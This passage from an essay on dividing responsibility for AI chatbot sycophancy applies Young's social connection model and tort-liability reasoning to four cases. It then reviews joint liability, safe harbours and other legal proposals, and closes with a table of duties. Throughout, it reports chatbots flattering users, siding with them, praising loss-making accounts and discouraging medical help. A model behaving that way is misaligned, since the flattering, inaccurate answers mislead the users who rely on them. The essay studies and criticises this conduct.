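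Young doesn't think everyone's share is equal. The full version of her essay, Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), began to set out how people could work out what to do. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, lists the four considerations she settled on, which apply to sycophancy roughly as follows:

- Power: developers have the most influence over how a model behaves, and legislators over what companies must test.
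- Privilege: companies and investors gain from the present arrangement, as do users who enjoy being told they are right.
- Interest: people harmed by flattery, and their families, have strong reasons to press for change.
- Collective ability: groups that are already organised, such as trade unions, schools and the 42 attorneys general, can achieve things that their members could not achieve alone.

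The last of these is easy to overlook when users are treated only as individuals who should word their questions better. The #Keep4o protesters got their model back because thousands of them complained at once. Users who want franker chatbots could organise too, though people who haven't noticed the flattery are hard to recruit.

Young's model fits sycophancy imperfectly. She was writing about domination and severe deprivation, and most flattery does much less damage. Her model is also meant for harms that nobody can trace to particular decisions, whereas OpenAI's launch of the April 2025 update was such a decision. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model leads people to play down culpability. Its example is the American public's culpability for continuing the Iraq war. A company could likewise play down its own culpability by describing sycophancy as a problem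 for society as a whole. Young meant shared responsibility to supplement blame, so this would misuse her model, but it would be easy to do.

Gunnemyr argues that taking part in a harmful process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a political responsibility to change it. Sycophancy offers some support for this, since regulators can do a lot about AI flattery even though they didn't cause it, and the raters who helped cause it can do very little.

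All of these principles make the developer primarily responsible for a model's general tendency to flatter, because it can fix the problem most easily, has the most control, knowledge and power, and takes a large share of the profits. They differ on users. A principle based on ease of prevention would have people with a lot at stake check what the chatbot tells them, while one based on fault would not blame people for missing flattery they had no way to recognise. Young would expect even those harmed by flattery to help change how companies build chatbots, without blaming them for what happened.

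### Four cases

When an adult tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his girlfriend and asks who was right, only he knows whether his account is fair. It is therefore reasonable to expect him to describe it honestly and to leave the decision about the relationship to him. But he can't see how often the chatbot sides with users, while the developer can measure this and train the model to point out that it hasn't heard her side.

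His girlfriend, who isn't in the conversation, can't protect herself. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a lawnmower whose maker warns customers not to use it where there are rocks. They think the maker shouldn't escape liability to passers-by hit by flying rocks, because people will predictably ignore the warning. For the same reason, a warning on the user's screen doesn't settle what a developer owes to the people its users talk about. Most of the burden in this case belongs to the developer. It should be mainly a moral duty, since a court could hardly decide how often the chatbot should have taken her side.

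A teenager who confides in a companion chatbot every night should bear hardly any of the burden. The operator profits from her attention, and it can estimate her age, limit her time and switch off memory. Her parents know her better than the company does, but they would have to read her private conversations to monitor the chatbot's answers. They can reasonably set limits and ask how she is, but they can't be the main safeguard.

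This is also the strongest case for a legal minimum. Young notes that labour standards let decent employers treat workers well without being undersold by less scrupulous ones. Rules for companion chatbots could similarly protect an operator that accepts less use of its chatbot to keep users safer. Liability alone is a less certain incentive, since Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says it's still unsettled whether Section 230 covers chatbots' answers, although the organisation itself thinks it doesn't.

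A professional who uses a chatbot to check an analysis can do much more to protect herself. She knows the subject, has the source documents and is paid to get the answer right. Calabresi and Hirschoff compare a company's liability with that of a spectator at a baseball game who chooses a seat without a protective screen. The spectator can judge the risk of a stray ball as well as anyone, so he should bear the loss. An analyst who has seen the chatbot's error rate and skips the review is in a similar position.

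But her employer should bear the main duty here. In another of Calabresi and Hirschoff's examples, a worker uses a machine carelessly, and the employer is still the better party to bear the cost because it knows workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse. A firm likewise knows analysts under deadline will skip checks, and it can choose the chatbot and pay for review. The developer still has to make the model read documents consistently and tell customers how often it fails, but it can't know which of the firm's spreadsheets matter.

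In the last case, Dana's, a deployer's system prompt asks for constant encouragement. The deployer wrote the instruction, knew the purpose of the app and earned money from it. It could have changed the prompt with almost no effort. The deployer should therefore bear the largest share of responsibility for any sycophancy the prompt added.

Encouragement isn't always wrong, and the same prompt might be harmless in an app for runners. The deployer has a duty to test the finished product on people who are wrong about something important, such as a customer who has misread her accounts. The developer still has to prepare its model for prompts like this one, and could make honest testing a condition of using the model. If the app would have called the accounts strong even without the prompt, most of the responsibility moves back to the developer.

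### Proposals for sharing responsibility

Several published proposals divide the burden in roughly this way, with different weaknesses. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some American states are considering joint liability for developers and deployers. If Dana could claim her whole loss from either company, she wouldn't have to work out whether the prompt or the training mattered more. The developer would also have a reason to watch what deployers do with its model. But it might refuse to supply small companies that couldn't pay their share.

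Other states would offer a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow approved practices for managing risk. This rewards careful companies and makes their costs more predictable. But a deployer could file a risk policy and leave the encouraging prompt in place. A safe harbour would be more useful if a company qualified only when tests showed that its chatbot correctly read loss-making accounts.

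MultiState also describes bills that would make companies liable for financial losses caused by materially misleading answers from customer service chatbots. Product liability usually doesn't cover such losses. But a money-coaching chatbot may not count as a customer service chatbot, so the bills might still not cover Dana.

Bertina and Shakeri place nearly all the burden on companies and regulators. They would stop chatbots from acting as independent counsellors on high-stakes matters such as mental health and major financial decisions, and ban misleading labels like "therapist". Companies would have to publish how their chatbots perform for different groups of users, and protect children and people in crisis. The rule against independent counsellors would have kept Dana's app off the market unless a qualified person supervised it. The rule would also take advice away from people who can't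 afford a human adviser, who are among those Bertina and Shakeri worry about most. The requirement to publish results has fewer drawbacks.

Business Standard divides the work more evenly. It asks developers to run longer tests and users to remember that a chatbot can sound understanding without having any professional expertise. But a chatbot can undermine users' efforts to protect themselves by discouraging them from seeking professional help. The newspaper describes a July 2026 lawsuit by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT gave him false advice about recurring dizziness and discouraged him from seeking medical help. He says he then suffered a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care.

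### Does sharing responsibility let everyone off?

Critics worry that sharing responsibility only brings back the problem of many hands, with each party blaming the others. Bertina and Shakeri call this "mutual deflection". Young hoped that people would cooperate more readily if nobody accused them, but Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues that Young's model is much less realistic and socially effective than its influence suggests.

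Economists make this objection more precisely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can prevent $10 million of harm by spending $6 million. If it would otherwise pay for all the harm, it will take the precaution. If a court always splits the loss equally between developer and deployer, the precaution saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer would lose money by taking it.

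Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, accept this objection in general but show how to avoid it by having parties share a loss only when all of them took proper care. In the example, the developer would take the $6 million precaution because otherwise it would pay the whole $10 million if the deployer had been careful.

Sharing those remaining losses can improve incentives. Carbonara and colleagues distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver can reduce accidents by driving sober or by driving less, and a court can judge the driver's sobriety more easily than whether each trip was worth making. A court can also check whether a company tested its companion chatbot, but it can't easily judge whether the company should have promoted it so heavily to lonely people. If the developer and the operator both pay part of the losses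 that careful testing doesn't prevent, both have a reason to limit the riskiest uses. Applying this reasoning to two companies goes beyond the original model, which has one injurer and one victim.

This solution needs a standard of proper care for each party, and someone able to tell whether the party met it. The same is true of duties that never reach a court. "Industry should reduce sycophancy" assigns a duty to nobody in particular, while "the developer's head of model behaviour must publish these results before launch" gives it to someone who can fail visibly. A workable division might look like this:

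| Duty | Who holds it | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's factual answers the same whatever the user hopes to hear | A named executive at the developer | An independent tester asks each question with and without the user's opinion |
| Test the finished product, including its prompt and memory, on users who are wrong | A named manager at the deployer | The developer or a regulator repeats a sample of the tests |
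| Set a standard test and protections for children | The legislature, through a named agency | The agency publishes its inspections and their results |
| Review important work before relying on it | A named manager at the firm | Reviewers record their own view before they see the chatbot's |
| Get a second opinion before a decision that is costly to reverse | The adult user | Nobody does, unless a dispute reaches court |

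The duties should also overlap. If the developer could skip its own tests because the deployer also tests, a careless deployer would be enough to leave Dana unprotected.

The user's duty is the hardest to enforce, but it is real. Dana owed it to herself, and perhaps to anyone who depended on her savings, to show the accounts to someone else. Developers can't know before a launch how many users will seek a second opinion, and a chatbot's flattery makes users less likely to. So developers shouldn't count users' checks among their safeguards.
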